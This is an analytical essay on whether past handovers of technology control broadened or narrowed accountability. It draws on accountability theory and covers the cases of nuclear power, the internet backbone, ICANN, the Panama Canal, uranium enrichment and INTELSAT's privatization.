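# Whether historical handovers of technology control broadened accountability or privatized it

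## The handovers and what accountability means

Since the middle of the twentieth century, governments and international bodies have several times given up control of a technology they had built or long managed. The United States let private companies own nuclear reactors and, ten years later, their fuel. It stopped funding the internet's backbone, ended its supervision of internet names and numbers, and gave the Panama Canal to Panama. A consortium of governments turned its communications satellites over to a company.

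Each of these handovers moved control of a technology from a custodian (the government, agency or consortium that had held it) to a new holder. People continued to depend on the technology afterwards. Shipping lines still paid the canal's tolls, some poor countries had few international telephone links besides the satellites, and a family near a reactor lived with its risks whoever owned it. After a handover, who can make the new holder explain itself to these people, and who can act if the explanation is bad? The same problem arises with advanced AI systems, whose control may also be transferred.

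| Technology | Year | Old holder | New holder | Legal instrument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear reactors and materials | 1954–1964 | US Atomic Energy Commission | Licensed private companies, chiefly electric utilities | Atomic Energy Act of 1954; Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964 |
| Internet backbone (NSFNET) | 1995 | US National Science Foundation | Competing commercial networks | End of the Foundation's agreement with Merit Network, the backbone's operator |
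| Uranium enrichment | 1998 | United States Enrichment Corporation, a government corporation | USEC Inc., a company with private shareholders | USEC Privatization Act of 1996 |
| Panama Canal | 1999 | United States, through the Panama Canal Commission | Panama, through the Panama Canal Authority | Panama Canal Treaty of 1977 |
| Communications satellites | 2001 | INTELSAT, an intergovernmental consortium | Intelsat, Ltd., a private company | Amendments to the INTELSAT Agreement, which member governments approved in 2000 |
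| Internet names and numbers | 2016 | US Department of Commerce | Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit | Expiry of the Department's contract with ICANN |

Five of the six handovers were privatizations, meaning that ownership or operation passed to a private body, whether or not that body seeks a profit. The sixth, the canal, passed from one government to another. We can't judge from the new holder's legal form whether outsiders gained or lost power over the people in charge, because a private owner can face a strict regulator and many competitors, while a government can ignore everyone outside its own ministries. A handover broadens control if more of the people it affects can afterwards obtain information, take part in decisions and impose consequences. If control stays as concentrated as before, and as hard for outsiders to challenge, the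 handover has only replaced one narrow owner with another.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

The word "accountability" was originally close in meaning to "bookkeeping". In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, points out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the relation has since almost completely reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. The word has also grown vague. Bovens compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrower definition.

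He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organization, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be the body that gave the actor its power, since courts judge many officials they did not appoint.

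Scholars have argued most over whether accountability requires consequences, and some would accept reporting and debate as enough. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from providing information without commitment because consequences are possible, even if they are never imposed. He counts fines, forced resignations and a ruined public image as consequences, and he does not require the forum to impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can usually enforce nothing, but it exposes waste, after which parliament presses the minister and the minister presses the agency.

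Neither publishing documents nor inviting people to help shape a policy meets this definition, though both are often treated as accountability. Publication does not require any particular forum to examine the documents and reach a verdict. Consultation contributes to a decision, while account-giving comes after it. Bovens considers both practices valuable, and openness a prerequisite for accountability, but he would not classify either as accountability itself.

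Lindberg (2013), who counted well over a hundred subtypes and usages of accountability in part of the literature, complains that defining it through an actor and a forum blurs the line between accountability and other limits on power. The complaint has some force for vetoes. Bovens lists a forum's veto among the possible consequences, whereas the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, put the veto under checks and balances, which prevent an act by requiring someone else's cooperation. Accountability in their sense always operates after the fact, as impeachment does, even if the fear of it changes behaviour beforehand.

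A regulator acts as a check on a company when the company needs its approval to resell a satellite, and holds the company to account when it can withdraw the company's licence for breaking a promise. After a handover, the new holder might have needed a great deal of permission to complete the sale, yet ten years later nobody can penalize it for what it does.

Grant and Keohane also don't count plain coercion as accountability. A state that threatens a canal operator with its navy constrains the operator, but accountability requires both sides to recognize a standard and one side's right to judge the other by it.

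### Those who gave the power and those who live with it

Grant and Keohane find two answers in the history of political thought to the question of who has the right to judge the powerful. In what they call the delegation model, the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power, and they abuse it when they exceed the authority of their office or betray its purposes. In the participation model, they answer to the people their actions affect. The case for the participation model is that people know and care for their own interests better than anyone else does, and that they deserve equal treatment, so each should have an equal say in collective decisions.

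Both models have a strict and a loose version. A delegate may have to do exactly what the principal wants, as an employee does, or may be a trustee who has discretion and is accountable for fulfilling the duties of the office. A judge, for example, may be doing her job when she defies the politicians who appointed her. Likewise, the people affected may instruct officials directly, or they may let a leader act and then approve or reject the results.

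The two models seldom conflict within a democracy, because voters both grant power and live under it. Grant and Keohane use the World Bank to show how the models diverge internationally. Governments created and fund the Bank, and the big financial powers control its board through weighted votes. When its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, severely antagonized the US government, he had to leave. Under the delegation model, that is how accountability should work. But the Bank also speaks of empowering poor people so that public institutions will answer to them, and it is hard to see how it could answer in the same sense to poor villagers and to the US Treasury Secretary.

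A handover disturbs the delegation side most directly. While a public agency runs a technology, its managers answer to a minister, the minister to a legislature, and the legislature to voters. A sale replaces this chain with one that ends with shareholders. Whether the people who depend on the technology can also hold its managers to account depends on what else the handover contains. Someone who thinks only in terms of delegation can overlook a lack of accountability to these people. Grant and Keohane warn that multinational firms, states and campaign groups hold power that nobody remotely representative of the world's population ever conferred on them, so they have no such mandate to violate.

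They identify seven mechanisms that operate in world politics. Four rely mainly on delegation: superiors discipline subordinates, states supervise the organizations they set up, funders cut budgets, and courts enforce rules. The other three involve participation. Investors and consumers can take their money elsewhere, peer organizations can withdraw support, and a diffuse public can damage a reputation. They admit that the sorting is rough, since a court that lets citizens sue powerful bodies also allows those citizens to participate. Privatization would probably weaken supervision and budget control and increase reliance on markets and reputation. That may be a good exchange, but it shifts influence from legislators and auditors to bondholders and large customers.

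### Five demands under one word

Even people who agree on who should judge may want different things from the judging. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, separates five dimensions that ordinary usage runs together:

- Transparency: the organization reveals the facts of its performance.
- Liability: it faces consequences for that performance.
- Controllability: it does what its principal wants, whether the principal is a ministry or a majority shareholder.
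- Responsibility: it follows the laws, rules and norms that apply to it.
- Responsiveness: it meets the needs or demands of the people it serves.

Koppell argues that conflicting expectations of this sort undermine an organization's effectiveness. He called the condition "multiple accountabilities disorder" and used the young ICANN as his case study. For example, an operator's licence may oblige it to keep up an unprofitable service that its controlling shareholder wants closed. If the operator obeys the shareholder, it satisfies controllability at the expense of responsibility, and if it obeys the licence, it does the opposite. Most of its customers, who never use the service and would like lower prices, may side with the shareholder, in which case responsiveness also conflicts with responsibility. Transparency and liability can conflict as well, because a company that pays for every fault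 it admits has a reason to admit few.

Koppell later studied twenty-five global governance organizations, focusing on the trade-off between responsiveness and responsibility. *Legitimacy dilemmas in global governance*, Edward Fogarty's review of the resulting book, explains that being sensitive to the leading powers' interests can make an organization worse at providing what the world as a whole needs, and that providing what the world needs can make it less sensitive to those interests. According to Fogarty, Koppell concludes that this tension can be eased but not resolved.

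Bovens objects that the parts of Koppell's five-part scheme cannot go on a single scale and that some are not parts of accountability. He argues that transparency helps accountability but does not constitute it, and that responsiveness is a standard for evaluating conduct. His narrower definition works better for establishing whether a new holder is accountable to anyone. Koppell's list is more useful for following disputes over handovers, in which a defender points to published accounts, a critic points to ignored complaints, and both have their facts right.

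### Four meanings of "broader"

A claim that a handover broadened control usually rests on a count of people. It is worth checking whether the handover produced more owners, more customers, more participants, or more people able to impose consequences.

Milton Mueller's *ICANN, Inc.* (2009), a paper for the Internet Governance Project at Syracuse University, helps explain why these numbers need not move together. It distinguishes four modes of accountability. Owners have direct accountability when they can vote a company's directors out, which shares without votes do not let them do. Customers have exit when they can punish poor performance by going elsewhere. A monopoly that gains customers does not become more accountable in this way, because the new customers cannot leave either. External accountability comes from an independent body that can reverse decisions or impose sanctions. Voice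 is the chance to take part in deliberation and express an opinion. Mueller separates "making your views known" from "making your views count", and thinks voice is arguably the weakest of the four. Without another mode behind it, voice has only the effect that decision makers choose to give it.

Participation in the strict sense means having a formal part in the decision, such as a vote, not just being consulted. Even formal participation can make accountability harder. *Accountability challenges confronting cyberspace governance* (Eggenschwiler, 2017) describes the "problem of many hands", in which many actors contribute to an outcome, so outsiders struggle to work out who is responsible and the contributors can shift the blame.

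An invented case shows how much the counts can differ. An island state owns the only data cable to the mainland. The cable has one owner and 50,000 subscribers. The island's 80,000 voters can dismiss the government that appoints the cable's managers, and any subscriber can complain to a tribunal that can order refunds. The state sells the cable to a new company, which issues shares to 20,000 people, but only the founder's shares carry votes. Subscriptions double. The company sets up a thirty-member users' panel to advise on prices. The law that authorizes the sale also abolishes the tribunal, and nobody lays a second cable.

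The number of owners has risen from one to 20,000 and the number of customers from 50,000 to 100,000, and thirty people sit on a new panel. But the number who can remove the managers has fallen from 80,000 voters, acting together at an election, to one. This comparison slightly understates accountability under the new arrangement, since small shareholders can sell and the ordinary courts remain open, and it overstates accountability under the old one, because few voters will bring down a government over a cable. Still, losing the tribunal reduced accountability, and growth in subscriptions does not make up for that. A rival cable might have done so, by giving every subscriber a way to leave.

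### Who should count

This leaves open whose power to impose consequences matters. On one view, everyone affected by a holder's decisions should count. On another, only people bound by those decisions should, such as those who must obey the holder's rules or accept its terms. To the extent that there is an academic consensus, it does not settle the question. Eggenschwiler quotes a formula from Bovens, Robert Goodin and Thomas Schillemans in which accountability links agents with those "for whom they perform tasks or who are affected by the tasks they perform", and the "or" leaves room for both views.

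Grant and Keohane argue that being affected by an organization's decisions is not enough to give someone a say in them. If it were, anyone who buys gasoline could claim a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and anyone affected by world interest rates could claim one at the US Federal Reserve. Within a state, the law defines a public because it is fairly clear who is subject to it. The world has no such public, and few people feel part of one. Grant and Keohane cite surveys across seventy countries in the 1990s in which only 15 per cent of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world. They suggest that "those affected" might mean those subject to a transnational body's rules in some cases, and the public of a particular region in others.

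The narrower count has the advantage that someone could draw up the list, but it leaves out people it should include. A family living downwind of a reactor is not bound by the utility's maintenance decisions and may not even buy its electricity, yet hardly anyone has a stronger claim to an answer. National borders cause the same problem on a larger scale. Grant and Keohane concede that a government can become more accountable to its own citizens while working against people outside, and that relying on domestic democracy could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, since rich countries are generally more democratic.

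The choice of who counts as the public can change the verdict on a handover. If only those bound by the handover's terms count, the Panama Canal's public is largely the ship operators who pay its tolls and the people who live and work under its authority. If everyone affected counts, it also includes shoppers on other continents. It may be possible to divide accountability, so that anyone affected can get information and comment on proposals, while only those most affected have the power to fine or dismiss. Grant and Keohane's suggestions for wider participation, which include greater transparency and public comment on proposed rules, go partway toward this. Dividing accountability this way would still require someone to decide who is most affected.

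People dispute that decision even within a single industry. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, proposed that ICANN should be accountable only to the registries and registrars, the companies that maintain and sell domain names under contract with it, because they are its primary users and supply most of its funding. NetChoice, a trade group, called the idea a non-starter in *Right Question, Wrong Answer* and pointed instead to the registrants, the millions of people and organizations that own domain names. Neither group includes people who use websites every day but don't own a domain.

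## Four readings of the record

People who have written about these handovers disagree about what they did to accountability, sometimes over the same handover. Most of the disagreement comes down to four readings:

- Broadening: giving up control let more people act against whoever held it.
- Loss: it ended duties that only public bodies owe, and insiders took the gains.
- Continuity: one narrow holder replaced another, so there was little accountability to lose.
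- Changed form: contracts, licences and courts took over from elections and ministers, and the result depends on what the custodian kept back.

Most of these writers studied one or two of the six handovers, and some studied none, so applying their arguments to all six goes further than they did.

### Broadening: users can leave and one state lets go

Milton Mueller, who distinguished the four modes of accountability described above, began his career watching governments open up telephone monopolies. In the 1980s the United States broke up its monopoly, while European countries privatized their state-owned companies and then exposed them to competition. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, he compared the change to the transition from feudalism to capitalism.

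The case for competition is that a customer can switch providers on her own, whereas a vote works only if enough other people vote the same way. A custodian that lets rivals in therefore gives each user a new way to penalize it, even if she never gets a seat on a board.

Supporters of satellite competition used this argument against INTELSAT. The consortium had legal immunities under its treaty, and its investors included national telephone companies that could decide whose satellites carried a country's calls. A private satellite firm had to ask its competitor's owners for business. They argued that removing INTELSAT's privileges would let broadcasters and telephone companies choose among satellite operators.

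Competition can't do the same for internet names, because computers everywhere need to agree on one list of top-level domains such as .com and .org. Here the case for broadening is about independence from any single state. In 1997 the Clinton administration announced that it preferred a global space governed by contract to traditional governance by national regulators or intergovernmental bodies. ICANN followed in 1998, but the Commerce Department kept authority over it. Other governments complained that only the United States had power over the new institution.

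By Mueller's account, US officials kept control partly because nobody trusted ICANN to behave well. When they agreed to give it up, they made reform a condition, so the handover produced new bylaws and accountability procedures. The Internet Governance Project, the research group that Mueller runs, credits the transition with ending US control and making ICANN more accountable. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the contract, had also ruled out any plan to replace the agency with another government or an intergovernmental body.

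The argument about the Panama Canal is simpler. Under a 1903 treaty, the United States governed a strip of land through the middle of Panama, and Panamanians could not vote for the officials who governed it. After the handover, they could vote for the government responsible for the canal.

If the handovers broadened accountability, we should find users getting better terms by switching suppliers. Outsiders should sometimes win disputes against the new holder, and the former custodian should no longer be able to impose decisions alone. More customers or more meetings would prove little. Mueller thinks ICANN spent years offering working groups and comment periods as a substitute for accountability.

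### Loss: public duties lapse and insiders gain

Because an American agency is part of the government, it must respect constitutional rights, take comments on many of its proposed rules and release many of its records on request. Private companies have few of these duties. US courts apply most constitutional limits to a private body only if they can treat its conduct as "state action", meaning conduct for which the government is responsible. Metzger, in *Privatization as Delegation*, argues that this doctrine is fundamentally inadequate for privatization. According to *Privatizing Public Rights*, excluding contractors from the state action doctrine removes constitutional limits where other legal remedies may not be enough to secure respect for democratic norms.

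Minow (2003) writes in *Public and Private Partnerships* that when a public activity passes to private management, officials and voters have less control over it and fewer chances to review it, and they know less about it if the information becomes private. Aman (2002) likewise expects public participation to shrink as governments delegate their functions to private bodies. Minow writes mainly about schools, prisons and welfare services that taxpayers still fund. The loss of oversight could be greater after an outright sale, because the legislature can no longer cut the activity's budget.

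The loss reading also assumes that insiders gain from a sale. The people who prepare a sale usually know the business better than the legislators who authorize it, and some of them go on to run the new company. At a hearing that the House Committee on Commerce published as *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000), Representative Ted Strickland of Ohio called the uranium sale "a classic case of massive insider enrichment". Joseph Stiglitz, who had opposed the sale as an economic adviser to President Clinton, was listed as a witness.

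Ben Tarnoff, a tech worker and co-founder of *Logic Magazine*, gives the most sweeping version of this reading. *Internet for the People* (Tarnoff, 2022) argues that the internet is broken because private firms own it and run it for profit. His history begins with the US government funding the research networks that grew into the internet. By the early 1990s more people wanted to join than the National Science Foundation's network could carry. The Foundation had always planned to turn the network over to the private sector, but according to an interview in the History News Network, it did so sooner and more completely than it had intended.

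Few people were online when the internet was privatized. As Tarnoff told Harloe (2023), most users arrived when it was already in private hands, so private ownership came to seem natural. The timing matters because if a custodian gives up a technology before most of the people it will affect have started using it, those people can't object to the terms.

Tarnoff says that Google destroys privacy and Facebook amplifies right-wing propaganda because doing so is profitable. In Bunk's *Build a Better Internet*, he describes the internet as a stack, with the physical "pipes" at the bottom and the services people use above them, and treats privatization as the theme that connects the whole story. He told Laczó (2022), in *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?*, that the current campaign against monopolies is not enough. This follows from his diagnosis, since breaking up a large firm leaves smaller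 ones that still have to make a profit. He proposes to "deprivatize" the internet by building publicly and cooperatively owned alternatives.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the network infrastructure to the services that run on it. The Foundation gave up a backbone, but it never owned Google or Facebook, so it could not have privatized them. In *Internet for the People*, an interview with Tarnoff, Hendrix suggests that privatization may have been a precondition for today's problems. That is plausible, but a privately owned backbone could also have supported very different services, for example under different privacy laws.

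Kesan and Shah (2001), in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, draw a narrower conclusion from the same handover. They blame the lack of competition that followed on how the government managed it, and propose rules for managing future handovers better. If they are right, a well-designed handover could have broadened accountability. Tarnoff's argument implies that better design would have helped much less, because the new owners would still have run the network for profit.

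If the loss reading is right, we should be able to name rights that people could use before the handover but not after it. Private operators should be refusing requests for records that a public agency would have had to grant. Executives and early investors should do well even where users get nothing better. Volokh (2026), reviewing Chiara Cordelli's book *The Privatized State*, observes that much criticism of privatization is empirical and treats public or private status as important only because it affects some other value. Most of the loss case is of this kind, so evidence could refute it. For example, the claim about records would fail if a privatized operator released more information than its public predecessor had.

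### Continuity: one narrow holder follows another

Critics of a sale can be right that the new owner is unaccountable but wrong that the sale reduced accountability, because there may have been little under government control. The Atomic Energy Commission built uranium enrichment plants in Ohio and Kentucky in the 1950s to supply the weapons programme, and the government controlled them for about forty years. Formally, the plants' managers were accountable to voters. But Representative Ed Whitfield of Kentucky reminded a House Committee on Commerce hearing of revelations that workers had unknowingly come into contact with contaminated materials. Those workers could not ask anyone to justify a danger they didn't know about.

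Other custodians were narrow in different ways. The Commerce Department answered only to American voters for its control of ICANN. Mueller told Hendrix that Jon Postel, the computer scientist chosen to lead ICANN, assembled its first board members "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily". The United States governed the Canal Zone, which lay inside another country. INTELSAT had many member states, but ordinary telephone users had no part in its decisions.

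Another premise of this reading is that people with a strong position before the handover keep it afterwards. They know the technology, hold the contracts and can afford to attend the meetings where others decide on the new arrangements. Even Mueller, who favours self-governance, concedes that taking part takes time and money, and that specialists and businesses with a financial interest end up doing most of it. A sale can also preserve a monopoly. Two years after the enrichment corporation's privatization, its successor was still the only company in the United States enriching uranium for nuclear power plants.

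Nobody cited here defends continuity as a general theory of handovers. The evidence for it comes from both admirers and critics of privatization, but to accept it, admirers would have to admit that users gained little, and critics would have to admit that the public body they want back was not very accountable either.

If this reading is right, we should see the same firms or officials making similar decisions before and after the handover date. Outsiders who failed to get information from the custodian should also fail with its successor. Testing this requires evidence of the custodian's actual conduct, including the complaints it ignored. Comparing a real company with the statute an agency was supposed to follow would make the company look worse than it should.

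The main objection is that unused powers still matter. Congress may neglect a secretive agency for decades and then investigate it, replace its leaders or rewrite its law. By 2000 both houses had held numerous hearings on the enrichment plants, including some on a federal programme to compensate sick workers. A handover that abolishes an unused accountability right is still a loss, though a smaller one than if the right were in regular use.

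### Changed form: contracts and licences replace ministers

Jody Freeman argues in *Contracting State* that privatization can weaken or extend accountability, depending on how governments use their contracts. She studied nursing homes, prisons and health insurance for the poor, which American governments pay private organizations to provide.

She accepts much of what the critics say. Legislators can take credit for a programme and blame the contractor if it fails, and agencies may lack the capacity to check whether contractors keep their promises. The people a service is meant to help often have no part in negotiating the contract, and they may have no remedy when the provider breaks it unless the law or the contract lets them sue.

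Freeman (2006), in *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization*, argues that contracting can extend public duties to companies that were previously free of them. A firm that expects to make money from public work will accept conditions in return, so the government can demand hearings before a provider evicts someone, publication of results, independent inspections or a right for users to sue. Freeman calls this "publicization", meaning that private actors commit themselves to public goals in exchange for access to the business.

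Her prison example shows how detailed such conditions can be. A model contract drafted by the Texas Department of Criminal Justice required private operators to:

- comply with constitutional, federal, state and private professional standards;
- obtain accreditation from the American Correctional Association within eighteen months;
- carry civil rights insurance of up to $2 million per incident and $5 million per year;
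- let officials inspect records and enter the prison at any time.

The department could end the contract for any material failure to comply, whereas the operator's only remedy against the department was payment for services already provided. Freeman points out that even government prisons might not meet some of the standards. A prisoner could therefore have stronger protection on paper in a private prison than in a public one.

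The outcome then depends on enforcement, as Freeman says. An agency needs money and trained staff to supervise a contract, and it has to look for poor service as well as fraud. Legislators also need to want that supervision. If congressional committees ask officials only about fraud, the officials will look for fraud and neglect poor service.

Contracts also constrain the government. During the savings-and-loan crisis, federal regulators encouraged healthy lenders to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress withdrew the treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its agreements. Freeman thinks the decision could have an enormous effect on regulation by contract. The decision suggests that a custodian handing over a technology should be careful what it promises the buyer,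 since the government might have to pay compensation if a later legislature imposes stricter rules.

Other legal scholars have tried to specify which safeguards must remain when a private body takes over. In *Privatization as delegation* (2003), Metzger considers private bodies that act as the government's agents. She would treat the grant of power as unconstitutional if there are no adequate alternative ways to hold them accountable. *Outsourcing the Constitution and Administrative Law Norms* offers more specific proposals for discussion, including applying open-records and open-meetings laws to contractors and giving their employees the whistleblowing rights of government staff.

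Freeman's argument fits the six handovers imperfectly. In *Intro to HLR Symposium on Public/Private Partnerships*, Moore uses John Donahue's distinction between contracting out a service that taxpayers still finance and leaving private buyers to finance it. Freeman's examples are of contracting out, where a state that is unhappy with a prison operator can threaten to hire another. A government that sells a satellite fleet can no longer threaten to withhold it, so its bargaining power is greatest before the sale. Her reasoning should therefore apply best where the custodian, or another public body, still controls something the new holder needs, such as a licence.

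If the changed-form reading is right, results should depend on who can enforce each duty, and so differ both between handovers and within the same handover. A duty with a well-funded supervisor and a penalty should last longer than a promise in a preamble. This reading risks becoming circular, because one can explain any broken promise afterwards by saying the contract must have been weak. To avoid this, we should judge the strength of a duty from its wording, its supervisor's resources and the available penalties before looking at how the new holder behaved.

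### Where the readings part

All four readings allow for some successes and some failures, so a single anecdote isn't enough to choose between them. They differ more clearly on five points, and for each point, one handover provides better evidence than the others.

The satellite handover is evidence about whether residual duties bind. A residual duty is a public obligation that the new holder must keep after the handover, and a residual supervisor is the public or treaty body that is supposed to make sure it does. Freeman's argument requires these duties to hold even when they are expensive to keep. Washington Monthly's *Privatization as State Transformation* (2016) casts doubt on this, saying that contracts and regulators have often failed to produce real accountability, especially where a business has far more expertise or resources than its regulator. INTELSAT's successor took on obligations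 to countries that depended on its network. Its treatment of customers who were costly to serve is better evidence of whether those obligations held than its treatment of profitable ones.

There are two disputes about competition. The first is whether rivals appeared at all, which Kesan and Shah largely deny for the internet backbone and for domain names. The second is whether rivals would be enough to broaden accountability. Moore points out that markets leave each buyer to judge what is valuable, and that spending counts as a vote, so some people have more votes than others. A large company can pressure its network supplier by threatening to switch, but someone too poor to buy a connection has no such influence. Minow is more hopeful, provided that governments attach public accountability requirements to the competition. Low prices in the backbone market would therefore support the broadening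 reading, but they wouldn't show that everyone affected had gained power.

ICANN is the obvious case for asking whether a community can overrule a steward, the body that looks after a shared resource on others' behalf. Mueller thinks the reforms accompanying the handover made this possible. A defender of continuity would expect the board to win anyway, or to lose only to companies with paid lobbyists. ICANN's history gives some support to that view, since it once let the public elect some of its directors, then abolished the elections after critics won seats. The best evidence that a community can overrule the board would be a case where a broad group of users defeated something the board strongly wanted.

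The sale of the government's uranium enrichment business raises the question of whether a private owner will serve a public purpose. Richard Burr, who chaired the hearing in 2000, said Congress had come to think the government should not run an enterprise whose customers were all private. But the company also acted as the government's agent in an agreement to buy uranium from Russia's weapons programme, and Strickland thought a company responsible to its shareholders should never have had that role. Both men could be right as long as the purchases were profitable. Under the loss reading, we would expect trouble once they became unprofitable. Under the changed-form reading, the outcome would depend on whether the government could enforce the agreement or appoint another agent.

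The last disagreement is about whether transferring a technology to another state widens control. When Panama took over the canal, it gained authority over its own territory, but shipping companies and foreign consumers may have gained nothing. Even within Panama, control could have stayed with a small political or commercial elite. Because the canal stayed in public ownership, privatization could not explain any loss of accountability there.

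## Satellites: can duties written into a sale bind the new owner?

When INTELSAT's member governments turned their satellites over to a company in 2001, they required it to keep serving countries that had no other good link to the rest of the world, and they kept a small treaty body to make sure it did. The company has since been through private-equity ownership, a bankruptcy and a takeover, any of which could have given an owner a reason to drop the duties or a way out of them.

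### Two ways of counting votes

INTELSAT grew out of an American plan. In 1961 the United Nations General Assembly called for satellite communication to be available to all nations without discrimination. The next year the US Congress created COMSAT, a company with private stockholders, and directed it to find foreign partners for a global system. COMSAT led the partnership that put the first commercial communications satellite into orbit in 1965. Eighty-five countries founded INTELSAT as a permanent treaty organization in 1971, and it had 148 members when it gave up its satellites.

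Katkin's legal study of the privatization, *Communication Breakdown?* (2005), explains how the members divided control. Each government had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, which met every two years and set general policy. Each also designated a telecommunications body, called a signatory, to pay for its share of the system. Most countries chose their state telephone administration, while the United States chose COMSAT. The signatories had one vote each in their own meeting, but a Board of Governors made the financial decisions, including setting prices, approving budgets and buying satellites.

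Votes on the Board depended on investment, and investment depended on use. In 1999, 22 per cent of INTELSAT's traffic went to or from the United States, so COMSAT had to supply about that share of the capital and could cast about that share of the votes. The next-largest stake in 2001, that of India's Videsh Sanchar Nigam, was 5.4 per cent, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress.

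A poor country with little traffic could therefore vote on general policy but had almost no weight when the Board set prices. Its main protection was a treaty rule that everyone pay the same rate for the same type of service, regardless of what it cost to provide.

People outside the consortium had less protection. INTELSAT was immune from lawsuits and could refuse to produce documents or to let its employees testify. When a would-be rival accused INTELSAT and COMSAT of boycotting competing satellite systems, a US appeals court dismissed the case because both were immune. The consortium was also less public than it appears from its treaty. According to Katkin, the eighty signatories owned by foreign governments held only about 30 per cent of the equity in 2000, and sixty-three private signatories held the rest.

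### Why the members gave up their satellites

Until the mid-1980s only INTELSAT could carry telephone calls and television signals between fixed points worldwide. The treaty let the Assembly object to rival international systems that would do INTELSAT "significant economic harm", but it approved regional systems for Western Europe, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. In 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required American competitors to INTELSAT. Every other member backed a resolution urging countries not to take part in rival systems across the Atlantic. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), authorized one anyway, and the company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988.

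The first fibre-optic cable across an ocean opened the same year. By 1996, cables carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic on America's overseas routes as satellites did. In 1999, more than 200 commercial communications satellites were in orbit, and fewer than twenty of them belonged to INTELSAT.

INTELSAT's competitors wanted to end its privileges, which included legal immunities and exemption from national income taxes. Some of its signatories also issued the licences that a rival would need to operate in their countries. INTELSAT's managers also wanted privatization, but they argued that the treaty held them back, because it obliged them to serve places no one else would and to negotiate decisions among 143 parties and signatories. The Board of Governors listed seven reasons why the structure could not last. One was that INTELSAT's procedures were slow and open to scrutiny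 by competitors. The Board thus treated some openness as a commercial handicap, though it might have helped outsiders judge the organization.

The Assembly resolved in 1999 to turn INTELSAT into a private company. Congress still passed the ORBIT Act in March 2000, despite the State Department's warning that legislation was unnecessary and might do harm. The Act required the successor to be an ordinary company with no immunities, barred any remaining treaty body from owning shares in it, and required the old signatories to dilute their holdings through a public share offering. Until INTELSAT complied, it could not expand its services to the United States. If it missed the deadlines, it could lose its existing American business apart from basic telephone and occasional television services. In return for complying, it could sell services within the United States for the first time.

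The Assembly approved the final terms unanimously in November 2000. INTELSAT's own managers and many signatories already favoured the plan, so the American threat did not create it. But the threat limited the other members' choices, for example by ruling out a public stake in the new company, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence that all of them wanted these particular terms.

### The terms of the transfer

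On 18 July 2001 INTELSAT transferred its satellites and nearly all its other assets to Intelsat, Ltd., a holding company in Bermuda whose American subsidiary held the FCC licences. The signatories received shares in proportion to their old investments, so ownership changed little at first. Former signatories held 86 per cent of the shares, and COMSAT, by then part of the defence company Lockheed Martin, was still the largest shareholder.

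The treaty organization kept its full name, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, but adopted a new acronym, ITSO. It retained the Assembly and a director general but lost the Board of Governors and the meeting of signatories, and it no longer had any part in running the satellites. Its new job was to supervise the company. In 2005 it had four professional employees, who worked in the company's Washington headquarters.

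The amended treaty set out three "core principles" for ITSO to protect:

- Global connectivity and coverage: the company must be able to link any country or territory with any other, using at least one satellite over each of the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific Ocean regions.
- Lifeline service: it must keep serving poor or poorly connected countries that depend on it.
- Non-discriminatory access: it must give all users a fair and equal opportunity to use the system, and may refuse them only on commercial grounds.

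The public services agreement, a contract between ITSO and the company, bound the company to these principles. It also required the company to offer a lifeline contract to every eligible country. These contracts capped the price at its pre-transfer level until at least 2013 and required customers to commit for only a year at a time.

Sixty-nine member countries qualified because they were poor or had few telephones. The income limit in 2000 was $755 per person a year, and the telephone limit was three lines for every hundred people. Other countries could apply if they had no affordable alternative to INTELSAT. The Assembly accepted forty-one countries and locations on that ground, fourteen of them for certain links only.

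The company also needed orbital positions and radio frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that registers them, deals only with governments, so a private operator needs a state to file on its behalf. The candidates included France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members chose the United States to hold the filings that existing satellites used, and the United Kingdom to hold those for planned satellites in other frequency bands. The American delegate accepted the filings as a "trustee" for the members. In a later petition to the FCC, ITSO (2006) argued that this made the United States directly responsible to the other members for making sure the company kept the core principles.

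These arrangements had visible weaknesses before anyone tested them. The same man signed the public services agreement for both sides, since he was INTELSAT's director general and the company's future chief executive. The amended treaty did not come into force until November 2004, more than three years after the satellites had changed hands, because too few countries had ratified it before then. The FCC had issued the company's licences three months before the Assembly settled the final terms, and had not made the licences conditional on the public services agreement. If the company broke the agreement, ITSO could complain of a breach of contract, but it was unclear whether the company would also have broken any condition of its licences.

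### Competition and poorer countries

In 2004 GAO interviewed five satellite companies and six experts, who were scholars and lawyers, about competition. All five companies and four of the six experts thought that satellite operators could enter foreign markets more easily than before. Most credited World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements and the privatization of state telephone companies around the world. Only one company credited the ORBIT Act, saying that telephone companies had more reason to consider other suppliers once the Act had broken their ownership link with Intelsat.

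Most of this testimony came from firms with a commercial interest in the answer, and it concerned sellers' access to markets, not the prices users paid. It suggests that large customers gained a real power to leave, which supports the view that the handover broadened accountability. But it also suggests that they would have gained most of that power without the handover.

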